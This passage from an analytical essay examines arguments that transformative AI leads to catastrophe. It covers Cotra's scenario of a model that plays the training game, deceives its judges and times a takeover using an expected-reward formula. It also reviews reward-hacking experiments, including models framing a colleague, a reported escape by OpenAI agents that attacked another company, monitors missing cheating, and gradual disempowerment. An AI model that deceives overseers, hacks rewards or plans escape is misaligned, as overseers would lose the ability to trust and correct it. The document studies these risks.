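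Users might have good reasons to do so. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best way to reach some goal with the resources available. It points out that one of those resources is the AI itself, which may be smarter and faster than anyone on the staff, so the best plan might be to put the AI in charge. A warehouse manager could refuse this advice, but she would be rejecting the cheapest way to run the warehouse, according to her own tool's calculations.

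### Market pressure

Branwen argues that buyers want results more than advice. Someone who uses a navigation program wants to be at her destination, and would probably prefer a car that drove her there. Human approval also takes time. If people account for a share *h* of the time a process takes, then even infinitely fast AI can make the whole process no more than

1 / *h*

times faster. In high-frequency trading, where firms compete over fractions of a second, a human who caused half the delay would limit the speed-up to a factor of two. A competitor with no human in the loop would win easily.

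Research has more room for human review. A drug project might take 1,000 days, including 50 that people spend reviewing plans and results. If AI shortened the other 950 days to 50, the project would take 100 days, which is the tenfold acceleration in Benjamin Jones's definition of transformative AI. The reviewers would still have their 50 days. A rival company that dismissed its reviewers would finish in 50 days and might take the whole market. Both companies would meet Jones's threshold, so the pressure Branwen describes affects only which of them wins.

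Removing people might even improve the work. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which a person and a computer play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Reviewers of drug trials could end up in the same position, although it is easier to tell whether a chess move was good than whether a trial was designed to answer the right question.

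Branwen's more original argument is that agency makes an AI better at learning, even if people only want information from it. Suppose a drug becomes toxic above some dose between 0 and 1 gram, and a program has to find that dose to within a thousandth of a gram. If the doses are random, it would need about a thousand tests. If the program can choose each dose based on earlier results, it can start at half a gram and keep testing the middle of the remaining range. Each test halves the range, so ten tests narrow it to 1/1,024 of a gram.

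He also points out that an agent can do whatever a tool can do by choosing not to act, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. AlphaGo, for instance, first learnt to predict the moves in human games. It became superhuman only after it began playing against itself and could explore positions that nobody had recorded.

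But Branwen uses "action" broadly enough to include a neural network's selection of which part of its input to focus on, which most modern language models do constantly. The dose-finding program chooses its data and may count as a very simple planner, but it can work without representing the possibility of being switched off. An AI can also learn a great deal without acting in the real world, since language models acquired much of their knowledge by predicting existing text. The argument makes some form of planning likely in the best systems, but it gives less reason to expect strategic awareness or goals that outlast a task.

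### Solving problems that take years

Another reply to tool AI is that finishing a long and difficult project requires goal-directed behaviour. An AI that has to produce a malaria vaccine within three years might find that the first candidate is toxic, a supplier goes bankrupt, and the regulator asks for another trial. Nobody could have written instructions for all of this in advance. If the AI still delivers the vaccine, it must have noticed each setback and found a way around it. That behaviour is goal-directed whatever is happening inside the machine, and Carlsmith's standard would also count it as planning.

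Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and that engineers can't get a docile tool just by wanting one. They mention two OpenAI models that looked for ways around obstacles. The o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test, and another model came up with a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Yudkowsky and Soares also observe that AI companies are trying to build agents because customers want them.

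This is a strong argument about a single AI that carries out a whole project by itself. It shows that something has to keep pursuing the goal, but people could do that instead. In the staffed laboratory described earlier, the human director deals with the bankrupt supplier and decides what to try next. The laboratory pursues the vaccine for three years, though no program in it has to.

A second question is how far the AI's persistence extends. A system that works around a broken test has shown it will overcome one kind of obstacle to an assigned task, but it might still stop when a person tells it to, or stop pursuing any goal once the vaccine is ready.

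### Scientific results in 2025 and 2026

The best evidence for great scientific output without wide authority comes from mathematics and theoretical physics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in physics, each of which might take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3.

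Both kinds of work begin with a well-defined question and end with an answer that other people or programs can check. The AI doesn't need a laboratory, a bank account or permission to hire anyone, but it could still be an agent. A computer program can check a proof line by line without information about how it was produced. One model might have written the proof in a single long answer, or a team of agents might have spent days trying different approaches and criticising each other's drafts.

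Accounts of the human contribution don't settle this either. In November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a paper by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song on the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. The three wrote that AI had generated the main ideas with "minimal human intellectual intervention", while they verified, simplified and clarified the result. This suggests that the AI could do the difficult part without much help, but it doesn't show whether the AI did so by planning or whether it needed to plan.

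If agents produced all the mathematical results, the case for tool AI would lose its best example, though someone could still argue that a less independent system would have found the proofs a year later. If a model instead wrote each proof in a single answer, it might still have planned internally as it wrote, so the results can't show that planning is unnecessary. They do show that AI can make major discoveries when all it has to deliver is a text.

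Evidence from software points more clearly towards agents. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026), and engineers there increasingly direct and review the work. Companies could have kept using programs that suggest a few lines at a time, so their move to agents suggests that agents save them time or money. But at Google DeepMind, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026).

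Some researchers are also building agents for science as a whole. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that takes a project from the first idea to a finished paper without human help. Despite its name, it is almost the opposite of Bengio's Scientist AI. One of the system's papers passed peer review at a workshop of a major AI conference. That is modest next to the year's mathematical results, but the system carried out every stage of the research itself. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, discusses similar systems that also control laboratories, so they can propose an experiment, run it and use the result to choose the next one. ARIA describes these as early shoots.

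### Sufficient, cheapest or necessary

Sufficiently capable agents would very probably be enough to bring about a transformation. In Trammell and Korinek's growth models, output grows much faster once AI can substitute closely for human labour. Agents that could do everything people do would meet that condition, and so would equally capable tools. As of late 2026, agents haven't produced growth on that scale, so the claim remains a prediction.

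There is good evidence that agents are the cheapest way to carry out long projects with many unexpected problems, especially in software, but much less evidence that they are the cheapest way to answer well-defined questions. If a model can answer a physicist's question for $3, letting it manage a budget and plan years ahead would hardly make the answer cheaper. Most economically important work probably lies between these cases, and much of it resembles the long projects. Agents are therefore likely to be the cheapest way to transform the economy as a whole, though the evidence from software may not apply to hospitals or construction sites.

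The evidence does not show that transformative impact requires agents, and how plausible that requirement is depends on the definition of transformative AI. In Benjamin Jones's model, research can become ten times faster if AI becomes extremely good at about half of the tasks. People could keep the other half, including all the long-range planning. PASTA requires more, because AI must also be *able* to choose the research projects. Even then, several modules could do the planning together, or people could choose to keep doing it.

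Still, nobody has transformed an economy with AI tools alone, and relying on human planners might slow progress more than these examples suggest. Planning within a task may also be hard to avoid in any very capable system. It is much less clear that the system would need a broad understanding of power, or the authority to act on it.

The risk estimates in the previous section don't depend on agents being necessary. If agents are the cheapest option, companies will tend to build them unless something prevents it, and the chance that some transformative AI is an APS system could be 90% even though a safer design would have worked. A government could try to require the safer design, but it would then have to stop anyone from taking a powerful tool, replacing Karnofsky's instruction to report the best action with an instruction to carry it out, and undercutting everyone who had obeyed the rule.

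## Whether training for transformative work produces unwanted goals

Even if transformative AI takes the form of agents, perhaps only because agents are cheapest, they might be harmless. An agent that planned for years to eliminate malaria, and stopped whenever its owners asked, would understand power without wanting any for itself. An argument that agents would lead to catastrophe therefore needs another bridging premise, about what the agents would aim at. One detailed defence of such a premise starts from how companies train AI.

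### Cotra's argument from training

In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Cotra argued that the easiest path to transformative AI would probably end in an AI takeover. She imagined a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex to do research in fields such as chip design and biotechnology.

She made three assumptions. The first, "racing forward", is that Magma trains the most powerful model it can and continues at least until Alex could defeat all of humanity if it tried. The second, "HFDT scales far", is that training with human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT) is enough to produce AI that can advance science by itself. Alex practises many kinds of work, from programming to business advice, and is rewarded based on human ratings or automatic scores of the results. Magma only has to make the model larger and the tasks harder. The third, "naive safety effort", is that Magma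 works hard to make Alex behave well in everyday situations but takes only basic precautions against a takeover.

Cotra found the assumption about training plausible enough to examine. She adopted the other two as a starting point without believing them. She concluded that if all three hold, an AI takeover is more likely than not.

Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people working at computers. It is then trained with reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward. Because Magma wants scientific breakthroughs, it chooses tasks that need long plans and unexpected solutions, and Alex becomes good at planning across many kinds of tasks.

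Alex also comes to understand its own training. It works on machine learning, reads about how companies build models and receives constant feedback from people. Cotra expects it to be as obvious to Alex that it is a machine-learning model as that dropped objects fall.

Alex then has an incentive to look safe whether or not it is, because its judges make mistakes. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth orbits the Sun, it would probably earn more reward by hiding this than announcing it.

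Suppose that Alex does 1,000 training tasks and that the judges' false beliefs affect 30 of them. A model that always reports the truth gets full marks on 970 tasks, while one that works out what the judges believe and tells them that gets full marks on all 1,000. If Magma hires better judges and reduces the 30 cases to 5, pleasing the judges still scores higher. The two models score the same only when no such cases are left. Cotra calls Alex's strategy "playing the training game".

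Finally, Magma releases many copies of Alex into the world. Research speeds up so much that people can judge the results only by crude signs, such as whether profits are rising. Alex could permanently guarantee itself the highest reward by taking control. If it has some other goal, control would let it pursue that goal without anyone retraining it or shutting it down.

Magma might catch an early attempt and punish it with a large negative reward. Cotra expects this to make Alex more patient, and a simplified calculation shows why. Call the highest possible reward 1. Suppose Alex gets 0.9 on average while people are in control, 1 after a successful takeover and −*L* after a failed one. If *p* is the chance of success, an attempt has the higher expected reward when

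*p* > (0.9 + *L*) / (1 + *L*).

With a penalty of 1, Alex should wait until its chance of success is above 95%. If Magma raises the penalty to 9, Alex should wait for 99%. The larger penalty postpones the attempt but doesn't remove the motive. The calculation assumes that Alex cares about its reward far into the future, which is one of the points in dispute.

### Stipulated and derived steps

| Step | Status | What it rests on |
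| --- | --- | --- |
| Alex learns many tasks and behaves acceptably in tests | Stipulated | The training method and the naive safety effort |
| Alex becomes a broadly able, creative planner | Stipulated | Racing forward, and the assumption that the training scales far |
| Alex understands its training and its judges | Derived | Information in its tasks and feedback |
| Alex looks safe while deceiving the judges when that pays | Derived | Mistakes by the judges that Alex can predict |
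| Alex tries to take control after its release | Derived | The value of control for securing reward or pursuing other aims |

Cotra assumes that Alex is an agent and argues that it would likely develop strategic awareness and unwanted goals.

She used a single "scientist model" to keep the story simple, but wrote that she mainly expected slower progress, more division of labour between models, and years of training through real use. She thought the argument would broadly carry over to that scenario. The incentive to please judges carries over easily, because every specialised model would have its own judges. The attempt to take control is harder to transfer, since models trained for different jobs would have to cooperate and might not share an aim.

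The explanation of why Alex would want control doesn't rely on the word "transformative", just as Karnofsky's argument about unintended objectives didn't rely on the definition of PASTA. An AI trained by the same method to run a chain of hotels would have the same reason to flatter its managers and hide its mistakes.

If Magma changed the training, for example to the kind Bengio proposes for his Scientist AI, the argument would no longer apply. Cotra mentions that people could chain together many small specialised models, or give a model feedback on its internal calculations as well as its behaviour. The danger she describes comes from the training method that her title calls the *easiest path* to transformative AI.

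Alex's impact does affect whether a takeover would succeed, which is a separate question from why Alex would want to take over. Research moves so fast that people lose track of what the copies are doing, and this gives Alex its opportunity.

### Could reward shape behaviour without creating a goal?

Reward might produce habits in an AI without making it want anything beyond its current task. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes three rival predictions. Powerful AI might pursue reward for its own sake, it might end up with an almost arbitrary long-term goal, or reward might only "chisel" into it a collection of situation-dependent patterns. The justification for all three is that an AI with any of these motives could behave in ways that training rewards. We therefore can't tell from a high training score which motive produced it.

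*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. The agent learnt to run to the right rather than to look for the coin, so its score was a misleading measure of what it had learnt. If Alex were a large collection of habits like this one, the last step of Cotra's argument would fail, because controlling a data centre wouldn't further such habits.

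Cotra allows that Alex might not care about reward. She compares it to an alien with complex desires that trace back to its training. She argues that whatever the alien wanted, it would probably be better off if people couldn't alter its mind.

This reply is convincing if Alex wants lasting results in the world, but much less so if its desires end with the task. Cotra's best reason to expect more than habits is that Magma trains Alex on long, unfamiliar projects where fixed habits would often fail. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from January 2026, adds that reward is a simple goal to learn. An AI that wants reward can pursue it directly, while one that secretly wants to fill the world with paperclips has to work out that a good score today will help it make paperclips later.

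Even an AI that wants reward may have limited ambitions, since it can want a good score on its current task without wanting good scores forever. The discussion of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* includes the view that such an AI would more likely than not behave in use much as it did in training. Its unwanted preferences would probably also be limited in time and resources, which would make it less likely to attempt a takeover than an AI with a secret long-term plan.

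### Could safety training instil acceptable aims?

Alex might also learn to want what its developers want. Cotra thinks a desire to help people is somewhat more likely than a random goal, since it would have earned reward early in training. But a helpful Alex that was always open about what it knew would have lost reward whenever the judges were wrong. To keep its reward high, it would have had to play the training game like any other model. It would then behave the same as an Alex with quite different goals, and training would have no particular tendency to produce the helpful one.

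Cotra thinks that even if Alex had bad goals, it might well follow some moral rules, for example by limiting the harm it caused during a takeover, without accepting permanent human control. She considers it unfair to compare Alex to ambitious people, most of whom don't steal, because Alex would be under the nearly absolute control of a group that didn't share its values. People in that position might rebel without being psychopaths.

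Her replies are strongest if reward is the main influence on an AI's motives. Developers now also train models on a written description of good character, often called a constitution, so it matters whether this character survives when later training rewards conflicting behavior.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. They used character training to teach it to follow five rules, including to avoid harm and never to game an evaluation, then rewarded it for breaking them. In one experiment, they rewarded answers to harmful requests phrased as maths problems. The original model's rate of seriously harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The models with character training reached only 60% in that time, but had almost caught up after 120 steps.

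In another experiment, the researchers trained the models on coding exercises that rewarded cheating. On a separate set of exercises that a model could pass only by cheating, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learnt to cheat, and it made little difference whether their constitution gave reasons for its rules.

Character training did change how the models justified harmful answers. When a character-trained model gave a harmful answer, its reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply in 92% of cases, compared with 34% for the original model. In one case, a character-trained model's reasoning described the object in question as "just a small weapon".

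A developer would not deliberately reward harmful answers this often, so the experiment is harsher than ordinary training. Some of the good character also survived. The character-trained models still cheated less on written tasks that did not resemble the coding exercises, and Khursheed and colleagues cite earlier work in which the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly when developers later trained the model's abilities. Safety training can clearly instil acceptable behaviour, but it is much less clear that the behaviour would last through a long period of badly judged rewards, which is the situation Cotra describes.

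### Experiments on cheating

Cotra's argument predicts that models will knowingly do things their users don't want when this earns more reward, and models already do this. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several companies that exploited bugs in scoring programs to get impossibly high scores. Misunderstanding can't explain the cheating, because the models showed that they knew users wouldn't approve and disavowed such strategies when asked. Researchers call this kind of cheating "reward hacking", and it doesn't require a model with bad intentions. *Countdown-Code* (2026) finds that it can emerge in otherwise well-behaved models from an imperfect reward and enough training, and can carry over to new kinds of task.

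A more worrying possibility is that learning to cheat makes a model behave badly in general. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which had learnt to cheat on the company's coding exercises went on to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious people. Later experiments with publicly available models gave mixed results.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with faulty tests and gave it hints about how to cheat. They then combined ten measures of misbehaviour into one score. The five runs in which the model learnt to cheat without any countermeasure scored between 0.25 and 0.36, clearly worse than models that hadn't learnt to cheat. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learnt to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour almost disappeared.

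This suggests that the spread depends on how the model interprets cheating, including whether it is permitted, as well as on the reward. Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same permission in advance, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as useful to developers. The model then expressed approval of cheating, even in a debate, but it became more misaligned than before, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55. Its stated opinions were a poor guide to how later training would change it.

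In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the Anthropic result with four models. All four learnt to cheat when the instructions described the tricks but told the models not to use them. Wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. The smallest model, Olmo 7B, had the highest rate, about 15% averaged over six tests, in a run that combined training on documents about the tricks with hints in the instructions.

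A single test accounted for most of that average. In it, the model plays a trading assistant and learns that its firm will expand the AI trading program if one more human manager breaks the rules. The model framed a colleague in 71% of trials. This looks like power-seeking, but the model might only have been trying to do its job well, because the expansion would also increase the assistant's trading returns.

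Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) designed the experiment in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* with Cotra's argument in mind. They trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on a more varied set of coding tasks and let the models discover the tricks themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Both models also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, but they scored close to zero on six tests of wider misbehaviour. The one exception was a test that Kimi sometimes failed even before the training.

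| Experiment | Models | How they learnt to cheat | Wider misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | From hints | Clear, unless the instructions allowed cheating |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 (7B and 32B), GPT-OSS (20B and 120B) | From hints, documents or both | Inconsistent; averages of 6–15% for Olmo after documents |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120B | By discovery | Almost none |

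Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learnt a set of tricks rather than a general drive for reward. In one unfamiliar test, a model could have searched the computer for the file that determined its reward. It usually didn't look very hard, but it exploited the file on the few occasions when it found it. The researchers also tried to provoke wider misbehaviour by telling the models that cheating was evil while continuing to reward it. The models soon went back to cheating but didn't become malicious in other ways.

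These results count against the idea that ordinary cheating reliably makes a model malicious. The published record may exaggerate how often this happens, since a commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post knew of several unpublished attempts that failed to produce the effect. But Cotra's argument doesn't require malice, because an AI that cared only about reward could behave well until a takeover became the best way to get more. She also argues that a takeover would result from a model applying its training *well* in a new situation. Yudelson and Ivanov's models may have lacked a general drive for reward partly because they weren't capable enough to acquire one, and they trained almost entirely on software tasks.

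### Finishing a task and wanting power

Suppose a company asks two AI agents to speed up a slow website by midnight. Both take extra computing power without permission. At midnight, one agent stops because the website is fast enough. The other keeps some of the computing power hidden for later. The first agent has a strong drive to finish its task, while the second has a goal of gaining power that continues from one task to the next.

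*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that people often fail to separate cheating from the motives behind it, such as a wish to score well on the current task or a plan to gain power in the long term. AIs with these two motives might look identical until they were deployed, but would then act differently. An agent with a strong drive to complete its task could still do great harm, for example by breaking into another company's computers to meet a deadline. But that drive gives it no reason to save resources for a later takeover, or to protect itself from retraining after the work is done.

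Tests of how hard models try mostly measure task drive. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its abilities to reach a given goal. If a model's separate skills suggest that it could complete 80 out of 100 tasks, but it completes only 60, it may not be fully using those skills. Most of the models tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed. Models have improved a great deal since then. Even a perfect result, though, would show only that a model worked hard on goals people had given it.

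*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) provides some evidence of opportunism. Five models played the word game Wordle on a computer that also contained a file with the solution. The researchers hid the solution at six levels of difficulty and ran each model 30 times at each level. Models cheated less as the solution became harder to reach. Two of them cheated every time at the easiest level and never at a harder one. These two may have been unwilling to put effort into cheating, or unable to find the file.

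80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that in July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents worked together to escape their testing environment and attack another company, Hugging Face, over several days.

Cotra, who helped investigate, considered this far more severe than any earlier publicly known misalignment incident. She wrote that it felt more than 50% of the way from the cheating of six months before to a full AI takeover. She thought another jump as large might lead agents to try very hard to keep a secret foothold inside an AI company, and that they would probably be able to establish one within six months.

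Her account of the motives is more mixed. Most of the agents that took part in the attack wanted to learn how to defeat the automated scoring of their tasks, which fits a drive to score well. They weren't trying very hard to hide from human investigators. But some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group, which a wish to score well individually doesn't explain. They may have been imitating human teamwork or have adopted the group's project as a goal. Either way, the incident weakens the earlier reassurance that separate models would find it hard to cooperate, but it doesn't establish that the agents had a standing goal of gaining power.

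### Evidence that would tell the motives apart

Researchers could learn more from situations where the two motives lead to different choices.

| Situation | An agent driven by its task | An agent with a standing goal of power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its task ends or its user cancels it | Stops | Tries to keep resources or access |
| It could gain access that is useless for the task | Ignores the chance | Takes it if the risk is low |
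| It could gain lasting influence by failing the task | Completes the task | May fail deliberately |
| Its developers plan to retrain it after the task | Has no reason to object | Has a reason to resist or deceive them |

One refusal to take power would prove little, since an agent with a standing goal might be waiting for a better chance. Researchers would need to vary the risk, the reward and the length of the task to see which changed the agent's behaviour. Højmark and colleagues propose a similar test for reward-seeking, in which researchers instil contrasting beliefs in a model. One copy might believe that graders reward short answers, and another that they reward long ones. If each copy changed its answers to match, even when a user had asked for something else, that would suggest that it was aiming for a high grade.

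Developers can already reduce some of the behaviour that worries them. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes training the models o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, though some rare but serious failures remained.

Part of the improvement might come from models recognising that they are in a test. For example, o3 might still take covert actions 13% of the time when it suspects nothing, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspected a test 97% of the time, the measured rate would be 13% × 0.03, or about 0.4%, the same as the rate after training. This is an extreme case, and the training may well have changed how the model behaves everywhere. But the test result alone can't distinguish between these two explanations, which imply very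 different behaviour outside the test.

The problem may grow as training continues. OpenAI also found that, during training meant to improve their abilities, o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a situation was graded or overseen, even in games and ordinary tests of ability. A model that reasons about its grader might have the goal of getting a high grade, or might just be trying to work out what an unclear question requires.

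Researchers often read a model's written reasoning to judge its goals, but the reasoning can mislead them. In some runs that Golechha and colleagues studied, a model wrote as though it were solving a problem honestly and then cheated. This happened more often when training heavily penalised the model for departing from its original behaviour. Khursheed and colleagues found that automated monitors caught a smaller share of the cheating by models with character training than by the original model. Training a model to have a good character may therefore make its remaining misbehaviour harder to detect.

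## Whether transformative impact takes control away from people

An AI with no goals beyond its current task could still end up outside human control if people relied on it so heavily that they could no longer take back the decisions they had handed to it. Another possible argument from impact to catastrophe therefore assumes, whatever the AI's goals, that AI with effects as large as the industrial revolution's would leave people unable to control it. The term "prepotent AI" includes this loss of control in its definition, because it means AI that transforms the world and that people cannot stop. Definitions of transformative AI don't include it, so the assumption needs an argument.

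### Four parts of control

Human control of an AI system consists of being able to understand what it is doing, correct it, stop it and replace it. People can have some of these abilities without the others. In a hospital that uses AI to read X-rays, doctors may be able to switch the program off without knowing why it keeps missing one kind of fracture. They may understand the fault but have to wait months for the supplier to correct it. If the hospital no longer has any radiologists, the doctors can stop the program but have nobody to replace it.

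As the amount of AI work grows, people find it harder to understand what the AI is doing. Imagine again a country with 100 million human workers and AI that does the work of 900 million more. If every person did nothing but supervise, each would have nine AI workers to watch, which is demanding but possible. If the amount of AI work then grew by 20% a year, after 20 years each person would have about 345 to watch, with less than a minute and a half for each in an eight-hour day. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect AI labour to become too fast, large and complex for close human oversight. People could use other AI systems to check and summarise the work, much as auditors read a sample of a company's invoices, but they would then have to understand those systems well enough to trust them.

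Correcting an AI requires people to notice its mistakes and make the effort to fix them. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably. Relying on AI can also erode skills. In one clinical study, doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided within months of starting to use AI. These effects are modest, and a hospital could counter the loss of skill by having its doctors read some scans without AI. Nobody has measured what happens after 20 years of relying on AI for most decisions.

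An AI company can stop its own systems quickly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. But if AI ran the ports, pharmacies and payrolls, stopping it would also stop deliveries, prescriptions and wages. Even if the switch worked perfectly, people might depend on the AI too much to use it, which would make the change practically irreversible, like the adoption of electricity.

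People can replace an AI only if somebody or something else can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in a skill once they think AI will take it over, so the skill might disappear before the AI is ready. Switching to a different AI can also be slow. The Republican chairs of two US House committees warned in a November 2026 report that American companies would need years to remove the Chinese models they were adopting, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs wanted restrictions on these models, so they had a reason to stress the difficulty.

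Automation on the scale of the industrial revolution would make all four abilities harder to keep, but the size of the change wouldn't by itself remove any of them. A country could pay for auditors, spare staff and a second supplier, though whether it would depends on its politics and markets.

### Resistance and dependence

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They focus on *active* loss, in which the AI undermines control, for example by disabling monitoring or copying itself to other computers. In a footnote, they mention *passive* loss, in which people rely too much on AI for decisions or other important functions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts both as loss of control.

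A town whose AI runs the water pumps could lose control of them actively or passively. In an active loss, engineers order the AI to shut down and it locks them out. In a passive loss, the AI would shut down when ordered, but the people who knew how to run the pumps by hand have retired, so the town would be without water by evening. A more reliable off switch would prevent the lockout but wouldn't help the town run its pumps without the AI.

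Evidence about active loss of control changed during 2026. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents couldn't yet work by themselves for as long as such a scenario would require. In July, more than a thousand OpenAI agents kept up an attack on another company for several days, which weakens that argument. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, still finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, but recommends that governments keep monitoring the abilities that could enable them. Even conclusive evidence that AI agents never resist shutdown would not solve the town's water problem.

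Dependence on AI can also make an AI's resistance to human control more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues list three features of an AI's surroundings that affect the risk: how critical the systems it works with are, what resources it can reach, and what it is allowed to do. An AI that manages cloud computers could copy itself to new machines far more easily than a customer-service chatbot. People set all three, often for convenience. If a firm lets an obedient AI move money and rent computers without approval, a later AI that disobeys could inherit the same permissions.

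The wording "extremely costly or impossible" covers very different situations, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its incident response scheme on this difference. The town could recover, though at great cost, by bringing in water by lorry and training new operators over a couple of years. Recovery would become impossible only if nobody was left to teach them, or if the lorries also depended on the AI.

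### Gradual disempowerment, step by step

Kulveit and colleagues argue that whole societies could lose control in much the same way. They start by observing that economies and governments broadly serve people's interests, though far from perfectly, and ask what keeps them doing so.

People influence institutions partly through deliberate action, such as voting, striking and boycotting companies. They also have influence because institutions can't function without them. Companies need workers, who decide what other companies produce by how they spend their wages. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this second kind of influence may matter more than the first, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

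AI that replaced human labour would remove the need for people's cooperation. Suppose a school programme costs a government $10 billion a year and brings in $15 billion in extra tax, because its pupils go on to earn more. A finance minister who cared only about the budget would keep it. If AI took over nine-tenths of the work those pupils would have done, the extra tax would fall to $1.5 billion, and the same minister would close the programme. Voters could still insist on good schools, but they would have to use their votes to get what the government previously had a financial reason to provide.

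People's deliberate influence would weaken at the same time. Strikers would have little leverage over a company that didn't need them, and boycotts would matter less if customers had less to spend. A government could put down a protest with machines instead of soldiers, who might side with the crowd.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", whose governments live on income such as oil revenue. They depend less on their citizens' taxes and can use the money to keep the loyalty of elites and the army. The comparison supports the mechanism but doesn't show that it is inevitable, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

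Institutions would then drift away from serving people. Some already profit from harming them. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes, and AI could make such campaigns cheaper and more effective. Fixing a problem in one area could also create a weakness in another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy food, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Companies that profited from automation could use the money to shape laws and public opinion, which would lead to more automation.

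The loss of human influence could stop at what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people are richer than today but have hardly any say in what the economy produces or the government does. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues consider a permanent loss of human influence an existential catastrophe and think it could end in extinction.

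### Disempowerment without an AI that wants it

This argument doesn't require an AI to have bad goals, or even to plan. A program that replaces a tax clerk can stop after each form. Kulveit and colleagues write that societies could drift away from human interests even if every AI system followed its instructions. The drift would come from ordinary decisions, such as a shop owner replacing her staff with AI because a rival has cut its prices.

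Saying that transformative AI might only be a tool is therefore a good reply to an argument about AI takeover, but it doesn't answer this one. An impact-based definition leaves out agency, but that doesn't mean AI that merely meets the definition would be harmless.

Some of these definitions come close to the condition for gradual disempowerment. Trammell and Korinek's requires AI to substitute closely for human labour. Cotra's growth threshold doesn't mention labour, although growth that fast would probably involve replacing much of it. Under Benjamin Jones's definition, AI could be transformative while people still did half the tasks in research, and companies would still need those people.

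### Substitution, competition and correction

The argument assumes that AI will replace nearly all human labour. If people remained essential for a tenth of the work, they could halt the other nine-tenths by going on strike. But that tenth might employ only a few specialists, as an oil field does, which would give most citizens no leverage. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If progress stalled when AI could do half of all jobs, a large part of the population would keep its bargaining power.

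US pay data fit the argument but are only a weak test of it. International Business Times's *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026) reports that employees received 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and that the year is on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929. One would expect this at the start of gradual disempowerment, but also in an investment boom that raised profits faster than pay. The share is also still far from zero, and it does not show who holds political power.

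For people to lose control gradually, competition must also be strong enough to defeat anyone who keeps people in charge, and attempts to correct the problem must be too weak or too late. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, disputes both assumptions and adds an objection about ownership.

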